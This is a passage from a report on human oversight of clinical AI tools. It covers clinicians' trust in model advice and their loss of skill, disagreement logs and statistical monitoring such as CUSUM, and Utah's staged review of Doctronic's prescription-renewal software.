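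When to show the advice depends on which error is worse. If the danger is that a tired doctor overlooks a rare disease, an early suggestion makes sense, particularly if a test can confirm it. An unexplained treatment recommendation has few other checks, so the doctor should record a plan first, even a one-line one. Before showing the recommendation, the hospital can also ask the doctor what finding would change that plan, to make the doctor less stubborn about it.

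Clinicians are also influenced when a model flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many difficult cases, but it suggests that readers treat an unmarked scan as advice not to worry, which they cannot override if they do not notice it.

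### Trust in working hospitals

Clinicians in a hospital form an opinion of a tool over months, whereas an experiment lasts an hour. Sepsis Watch, a deep learning model at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch its output and phone the doctor about patients at high risk. The doctor hears from a colleague who has looked at the record and can discuss the patient, although neither of them can say exactly why the model rated the patient as high risk.

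Sivaraman and colleagues count Sepsis Watch and TREWS, both early warning systems for sepsis, among the few systems that clinicians have accepted. They suggest that clinicians accepted these tools because developers could test them against known outcomes, and because the tools helped staff coordinate care without replacing their judgement. They also mention that clinicians who distrusted the tools could easily ignore them. This last reason weakens the other two, since a doctor gives up nothing by accepting a tool they are free to ignore. They also note that early warning systems for sepsis have tended not to change treatment or outcomes.

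*Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a study of rare diseases that distinguishes trust between people from trust in a tool's reliability. Sepsis Watch seems to have deliberately built trust between people. That is sensible if the nurse knows how often the model is wrong and in which patients. Otherwise the doctor trusts the model just because they trust the nurse. In the Imperial College simulation, the nurse persuaded two doctors to change their minds and accept unsafe advice, although the nurse knew no more about the system than they did.

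In a study published in 2022, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed three departments in an American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account in their final judgement. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to what they knew and could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their decisions.

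The comparison covers only three departments, which differed in their tasks and tools as well as their habits, but it fits the experiments. Clinicians used an unexplained result when they could connect it to evidence of their own, which a scan usually provides.

### What makes trust justified

A good track record is the obvious reason to trust a model that doesn't explain its advice, but clinicians tend to accept far too short a record. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists then rated correctly.

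| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. The 30% error rate is far higher than that of products in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences, so these figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. They do show that people need little evidence to trust a system, since ten right answers in a row are statistically compatible with an error rate of about 26%.

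The most useful record is still the hospital's own count of how often clinicians and the model were each right when they disagreed. Local testing matters because wide use elsewhere proves very little. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without recognising these failures. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population.

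Feedback on outcomes can correct a clinician's impression of a model, but only if it also covers the advice they rejected. A doctor who follows an alert about a heart tracing soon learns from the ultrasound whether it was right, but one who dismisses the alert orders no scan and may never learn that the patient had a weak heart. Doctors will therefore remember the false alarms but not the correct alerts they dismissed, and will trust the model less over time. A hospital can counter this by offering the ultrasound to a random sample of patients whose doctors dismissed the alert, and by telling those doctors the results.

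For vasopressin, this kind of feedback could do harm. Most patients with septic shock survive with usual care, so a run of survivors after early treatment would seem to show that the model's advice works even if it doesn't. Doctors should base their trust in this model on trials instead of their own experience. When Nagendran and colleagues asked how important different types of evidence would be for using an AI system, doctors rated randomised trials at 3.33 out of 5 and observational studies at 3.01. The difference is surprisingly small, given how misleading observational results for this kind of model can be.

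Having a known person to ask helps most when the question is about the model's limits, such as whether it handles patients on dialysis, but that person is no substitute for the model's track record. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The person should therefore be able to show the hospital's figures and have the authority to pass on complaints.

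General training in AI seems to offer limited protection against incorrect advice. In another trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. Those who received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course was not enough to protect them, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison.

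### Loss of skill among reviewers

Clinicians can tell when to trust a model only if they can still judge a case without it, and regular use may weaken that ability. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways this can happen. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill someone already has. *Never-skilling* means a trainee doesn't develop a skill because the AI does the work that would have taught it, and *mis-skilling* means learning the AI's mistakes.

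There is still little direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. Sánchez's October 2026 review found only one study that measured it. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark *adenomas* (bowel growths that can become cancer) during colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction, 1,443 in total by 19 doctors. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

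Each of the clinicians had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). Their experience makes the result more worrying, but it also raises doubt about the word "deskilling", since experts are unlikely to lose so much skill in three months. They may have paid less attention on days without the software because they had become used to its help. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since the study did not assign them at random. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Lenharo that other studies need to confirm the effect.

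Evidence for never-skilling comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. Clinicians who review AI recommendations also have to find errors, so a hospital should be careful about letting trainees see a model's answer before they have tried the case.

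In an American survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that operators who do not have to stay engaged may rely too much on the software and make more errors than those who intervene regularly.

Some doctors are less concerned. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, once feared that younger surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications.

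The comparison works for skills that a technology replaces, but not for review, because a hospital keeps reviewers to catch the model's errors. If reviewers lose that ability, the hospital should either retrain them or stop counting their review as a safeguard. At a conference that Tanner attended, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to keep.

Mori says there is no established solution. The simplest would be for clinicians to work without the model on some days, but this could harm patients. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy software that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. A hospital could avoid this risk by using old cases. Each month a radiologist might read 20 past scans without the model, including some the model got wrong, and then learn the diagnoses. This would keep the radiologist in practice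 and show whether their unaided accuracy was falling.

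## Checking performance over repeated cases

Reading old cases can show whether a radiologist is keeping their skills. A hospital also needs to know how well its clinicians and the model are doing together on current patients, and no single case can show that. A doctor who waits to start vasopressin and sees the patient recover may have been right or just lucky. Luck largely evens out over several hundred cases, if somebody records them and their outcomes.

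Few published projects seem to arrange checks on performance over repeated cases. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. This goes further than the finding, because a hospital may monitor a model without mentioning it in a paper, particularly if the researchers wrote the paper soon after launch. The article names neither the review nor its authors, so readers cannot easily check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies.

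### A log of disagreements

A *disagreement log* records every case in which the model's recommendation differed from the clinician's own plan, whichever of the two prevailed.

| Entry | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, inputs as the model received them, output and confidence | Rerunning the case on a later version |
| Size of departure | Within guidelines, outside guidelines but within practice, or outside both | Separate error rates for each size |
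| Clinician's plan | What the clinician meant to do before seeing the advice | Finding correct plans that clinicians gave up |
| Action | Followed, followed in part or refused, with the reason | Finding compromises that nobody has tested |
| Outcome | What to measure, and on what date | Stopping anyone from choosing a flattering measure later |
| Verdict | Model right, clinician right, both acceptable, neither or unknown | Counting |

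Hospitals are most likely to skip the third entry. Without it, the log contains only overrides and omits cases in which a doctor dropped a good plan because of bad advice. The hospital should also count the cases in which the model and the clinician agreed, so that it can calculate how often they disagree. Thirty disagreements are 30% of 100 cases but only 1% of 3,000.

Several people should review the log at different intervals. A pharmacist or senior nurse can check new entries each day for signs of serious harm. Once a month, two clinicians who did not treat the patients can judge the entries whose outcomes are due. A committee with the authority to restrict the model can meet every quarter, or immediately if something goes badly wrong. The vendor may supply data but should not judge the entries.

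The right date to judge a decision depends on the type of decision. An ultrasound can show within a week or two whether a heart-tracing flag was correct, and the VASSPR trial counted deaths from septic shock at 28 days. It may take two or three years to learn whether a clinician was right to dismiss a mammogram flag, and by then the hospital may have replaced the model. Staff should set the review date when the clinician makes the decision, and treat the result as "unknown" until that date.

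### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a doctor rejects a recommendation, nobody learns how the patient would have done if the doctor had followed it, so the entry for that case can't show whether the recommendation was right. The same problem limits off-policy evaluation, which uses past treatment records to estimate how a model would perform before launch. It remains once the model is in use, because when a doctor follows a recommendation, nobody learns how the patient would have done under the doctor's own plan.

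The simplest remedy is to offer a confirmatory test to some of the patients whose doctors rejected the advice. Suppose a model flags 200 heart tracings. Doctors order an ultrasound for 120 of the patients and find 36 weak hearts. They dismiss the other 80 flags. The hospital then offers an ultrasound to 40 of those 80 patients, chosen at random, and finds four more weak hearts.

Four of the 40 scans were positive, and each of the 40 patients represents two dismissed patients, so about eight of the 80 had a weak heart. The model was therefore right in about 44 of its 200 flags, or 22%, compared with 30% among the patients whose doctors ordered scans. The doctors dismissed about eight of the 44 patients the model had correctly flagged. The estimate of eight is rough because it is based on only four positive scans, and it may also be biased if the patients who declined the scan differ from those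 who accepted.

Where no test exists, a panel can judge the decision. Its members should see the record only up to the decision, with the two options in random order and no sign of which came from the model. They should not know the outcome, because a death makes almost any decision look worse. Panels are good at spotting a missed allergy or drug interaction. They are much less useful for judging a departure from established practice, which they, like any second doctor, may reject simply because it is unusual.

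The third remedy is random assignment, which can show whether patients do better when treated according to the model's advice. It is ethical only if some competent doctors would choose each option, the patient consents and an ethics committee approves. The comparison between starting vasopressin early and starting it late in VASSPR met this standard. Testing a treatment outside both guidelines and practice would not meet it, except perhaps in a trial with much stricter safeguards.

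A trial needs far fewer patients if it randomises only those for whom the doctor and the model recommend different treatments. Suppose 60% of these patients recover on the doctor's plan and 70% on the model's. The trial would need about 350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the doctor and the model disagree about one patient in five, the hospital would have to see about 3,500 patients to find those 700. A trial that randomised everybody would need roughly 18,000 patients, because four in five would get the same treatment in either group, shrinking the difference in recovery rates from ten percentage points to two.

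### How many cases are enough

A run of cases without a serious error is reassuring only if it is long. If the true error rate is p, then:

chance of no errors in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual convention is to take the highest rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time.

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
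| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital that wants to show an error rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 cases in total if one error turns up. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.03% would often fail the stricter test, because it would get through 3,000 cases without an error only about 41% of the time.

These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the error rate could still be as high as 2.4% after 250 cases in which they found no errors. The figures also apply to only one kind of recommendation at a time. If 5% of a model's recommendations are departures, collecting 3,000 departures takes 60,000 recommendations, and most hospitals will never have that many.

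Spot checks can miss rare errors. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A sample needs about 600 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A hospital that checks 100 cases a month should therefore combine its results over several months instead of treating each month without errors as a success.

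### A running score

A hospital that waits for 250 cases before checking the results may use a bad model for months. But checking after every case makes it more likely that a run of bad luck will be mistaken for a real fault. If the hospital repeats an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level ten times as cases accumulate, the chance of a false alarm rises to nearly 20%.

*Sequential monitoring* accounts for repeated checks of the results. One of the simplest methods is the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), which came from quality control in factories. The hospital first chooses an error rate it can accept and one it cannot, for example 2% and 6%.

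1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each wrong recommendation, staff multiply the score by 3, which is 6% divided by 2%.
3. After each right one, they multiply it by about 0.96, which is 94% divided by 98%.
4. If the score falls below 1, they reset it to 1.
5. If the score reaches 20, they suspend the model and investigate.

An error triples the score because it is three times as likely at the bad rate as at the good rate. The method gets its name from adding logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying. Without the reset, 500 error-free cases would lower the score so much that staff might not notice a later fault for another 900 cases.

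In the following invented example, the model makes its first error in case 40.

| Case with an error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 58 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 66 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 97 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 110 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
| 120 | 10.7 | 32.0 |

The hospital suspends the model after case 120, whereas a review scheduled for case 250 would have come 130 patients later. With these settings, a model that is wrong 6% of the time triggers the alarm after about 90 cases on average. A model that is wrong 2% of the time causes a false alarm about once in 1,400 cases. That rate seems acceptable, since a false alarm leads to an investigation and some days of usual care.

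Like any count of errors, the method works only if someone knows whether each recommendation was right. It also needs more cases when errors are rarer. With the same alarm limit, distinguishing an error rate of 0.3% from one of 0.1% takes nearly 2,000 cases.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has applied staged review to software that renews prescriptions. The pilot covers drugs that a patient already takes, so the software only continues established treatment. Even so, it is the most fully documented example of a state reducing human review in steps.

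The company, Doctronic, runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Its contract with the state is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The pilot went live in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the medication's label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician.

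| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase 3, the company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system every year.

Under the agreement, the initial physician review covers 250 patients in total, and the phase 2 review covers every decision. Press reports give different numbers. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company samples 10% of cases in phase 2.

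The first difference is large. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so a separate count of 250 prescriptions for each class could have meant reviewing 2,250. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven would be taking one of its five blood thinners. Even if all seven cases were free of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 35%. An error-free phase 1 would therefore give some evidence about renewals in general but almost none about the most dangerous ones.

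The agreement also lists what the company must measure, including how often the software approves a request and how often physicians agree with it. The list gives no figure the software must reach before moving to the next phase. The company must separately report any harm it learns of. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires "consistent safety" in phase 1, which leaves the state free to decide afterwards what counts as consistent.

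### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 100 requests.

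| What the software did | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6 wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a physician (28) | 19 | 9 thought it overcautious |

When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure overstates the software's performance, because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the approved cases too.

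The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. If it contained 200 recommended renewals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, rather than exactly 91%. More basically, the physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, neither the software nor the physician would have known, and the log would show agreement. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that its chair, Alan Smith, warned about incomplete histories in May.

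Doctronic also analysed the disagreements and rated them on a published scale of medical risk. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, gives the ratings for the first three months as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

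### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request, writing that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses and checks for side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

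The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot. It said that a physician still reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. These are good reasons not to suspend it during phase 1, when the software cannot send a prescription by itself, but they do not address phase 3, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician having seen them.

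The board, which only advises the state, ratified its letter unanimously in May. In June it met the AI office and outside experts, and the board and the office have since formed a joint working group. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a critique published in March, had objected that nobody planned an independent evaluation, and the state has since started one. After seven months the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, with an option to extend it once by up to a year.

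Utah went further in September, when it launched a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions daily after the software issues them, and then checks a weekly sample for later patients. Even if the first 100 cases had no serious errors, the serious error rate could still be 3%, which may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a blood thinner. The law professor Sara Gerke told the publication that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the software needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's renewals, according to Associated Press'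 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Why agreement cannot validate a departure

Doctronic's software is supposed to do what a careful physician would do, so agreement with physicians is a reasonable first test. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, which is about as much agreement as one could expect from software that copies ordinary practice.

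A model can be more accurate than doctors only if it sometimes disagrees with them. As a hypothetical example, we can compare three models on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, of which doctors get 90 right.

| Model | Agrees with doctors | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies doctors, including their errors | 100 | 90 |
| Always right | 90 | 100 |
| Repeats the doctors' ten errors and adds ten of its own | 90 | 80 |

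The copy scores highest for agreement, although the second model is better for patients. The second and third models get the same score, although the second is always right and the third is wrong in one case out of five. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a 90% agreement rate whether the model is better or worse than its doctors. To find out, it has to check the outcomes of the ten cases where the model and the doctors disagreed.

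Developers can also do harm by using agreement with clinicians as a target. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. This may be sensible for renewals. But if developers tuned a model like OVISS's to reduce overrides, they would gradually remove the recommendations that differ from clinicians' choices, including the good ones the model was built to produce.

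A hospital should use the rate at which clinicians depart from the model's recommendations only to find cases worth examining. A sudden rise in disagreement may reveal a broken data feed, and repeated refusals for the same reason may reveal a group of patients whom the model handles badly.

### Widening, narrowing and withdrawing authority

A model's authority should be limited to one version, one kind of recommendation and one patient population. A good record of renewing blood pressure tablets does not justify letting the same software renew blood thinners.

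| Change | What should trigger it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Widen by one step | Enough cases by a standard set beforehand, known outcomes for a sample of refusals, and no unresolved alarm | A committee independent of the vendor |
| Narrow | Signs of errors with one drug, patient group or machine, even if chance could explain them | The clinical lead, with the committee's review |
| Withdraw | An alarm across all cases, serious harm that the advice probably caused, or no staff to monitor the model | Any designated senior clinician, at once |

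Before a hospital gives a model more authority to depart from usual practice, it needs evidence of outcomes for that kind of departure. Where a confirmatory test exists, the hospital can collect this evidence itself. For treatments, it usually needs a randomised trial, and doctors' approval of the model's advice cannot replace one, however many cases they approve.

Narrowing the use of AI software should take less evidence than widening it, just as stopping a trial for harm should take less evidence than stopping it for benefit. But a programme that switched off cancer-screening software after every minor fault would miss some cancers. In the German screening study, radiologists with such software found about one more cancer per 1,000 women than those without it.

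In a memo of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed tighter limits on Doctronic's prescription-renewal software. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, would be removed from the software's list, and the software could no longer renew short courses of steroids by itself. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results. The State of Utah's slides list one drug as removed.

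This is how narrowing should work, since the office acted on clinicians' concerns before anyone had reported serious harm. The memo also shows how hard it is to set limits in advance. It describes the exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as one of the pilot's safeguards, but then proposes laboratory checks for several drugs that were on the list from the start.

*Software updates.* TechTarget reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than the original version received. The contract should therefore require the vendor to announce every change, including a change of the underlying language model. Before the new version goes live, the hospital can run it on stored cases from the disagreement log and a random sample of the others. If its advice differs from the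 old version's in, for example, 150 of 5,000 cases, clinicians can review those 150 instead of repeating the whole evaluation.

The old evidence still applies to the recommendations that stayed the same, at least in patients like those in the stored cases. For any kind of recommendation that changed, the count of clean cases should restart at zero and the model should go back one phase. After a large change, the model should go through another silent trial.

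Outcomes arrive late, so the hospital should also watch the model's inputs and outputs for changes in patients, equipment or practice. If a model that used to flag 2% of tracings flags 5% after the hospital buys new machines, somebody should find out why before more patients have scans they may not need. In Aberdeen, a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled an AI tool's recall rate, and staff could see the change without waiting for diagnoses. A hospital that opens a clinic for a new group of patients should treat the model as untested there. New guidelines also matter because a recommendation that used to depart from established practice may now match it, or the reverse.

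Reviewers' performance can also change. If staff cuts halve the time for each review, the AI's record may appear to improve because hurried reviewers log fewer disagreements. The hospital can test for this by adding a few old cases with known errors to the review queue, telling reviewers that it does this but not when.

Switching the model off after an alarm is safe only if the staff can still manage without it, which is another reason for regular practice on old cases.
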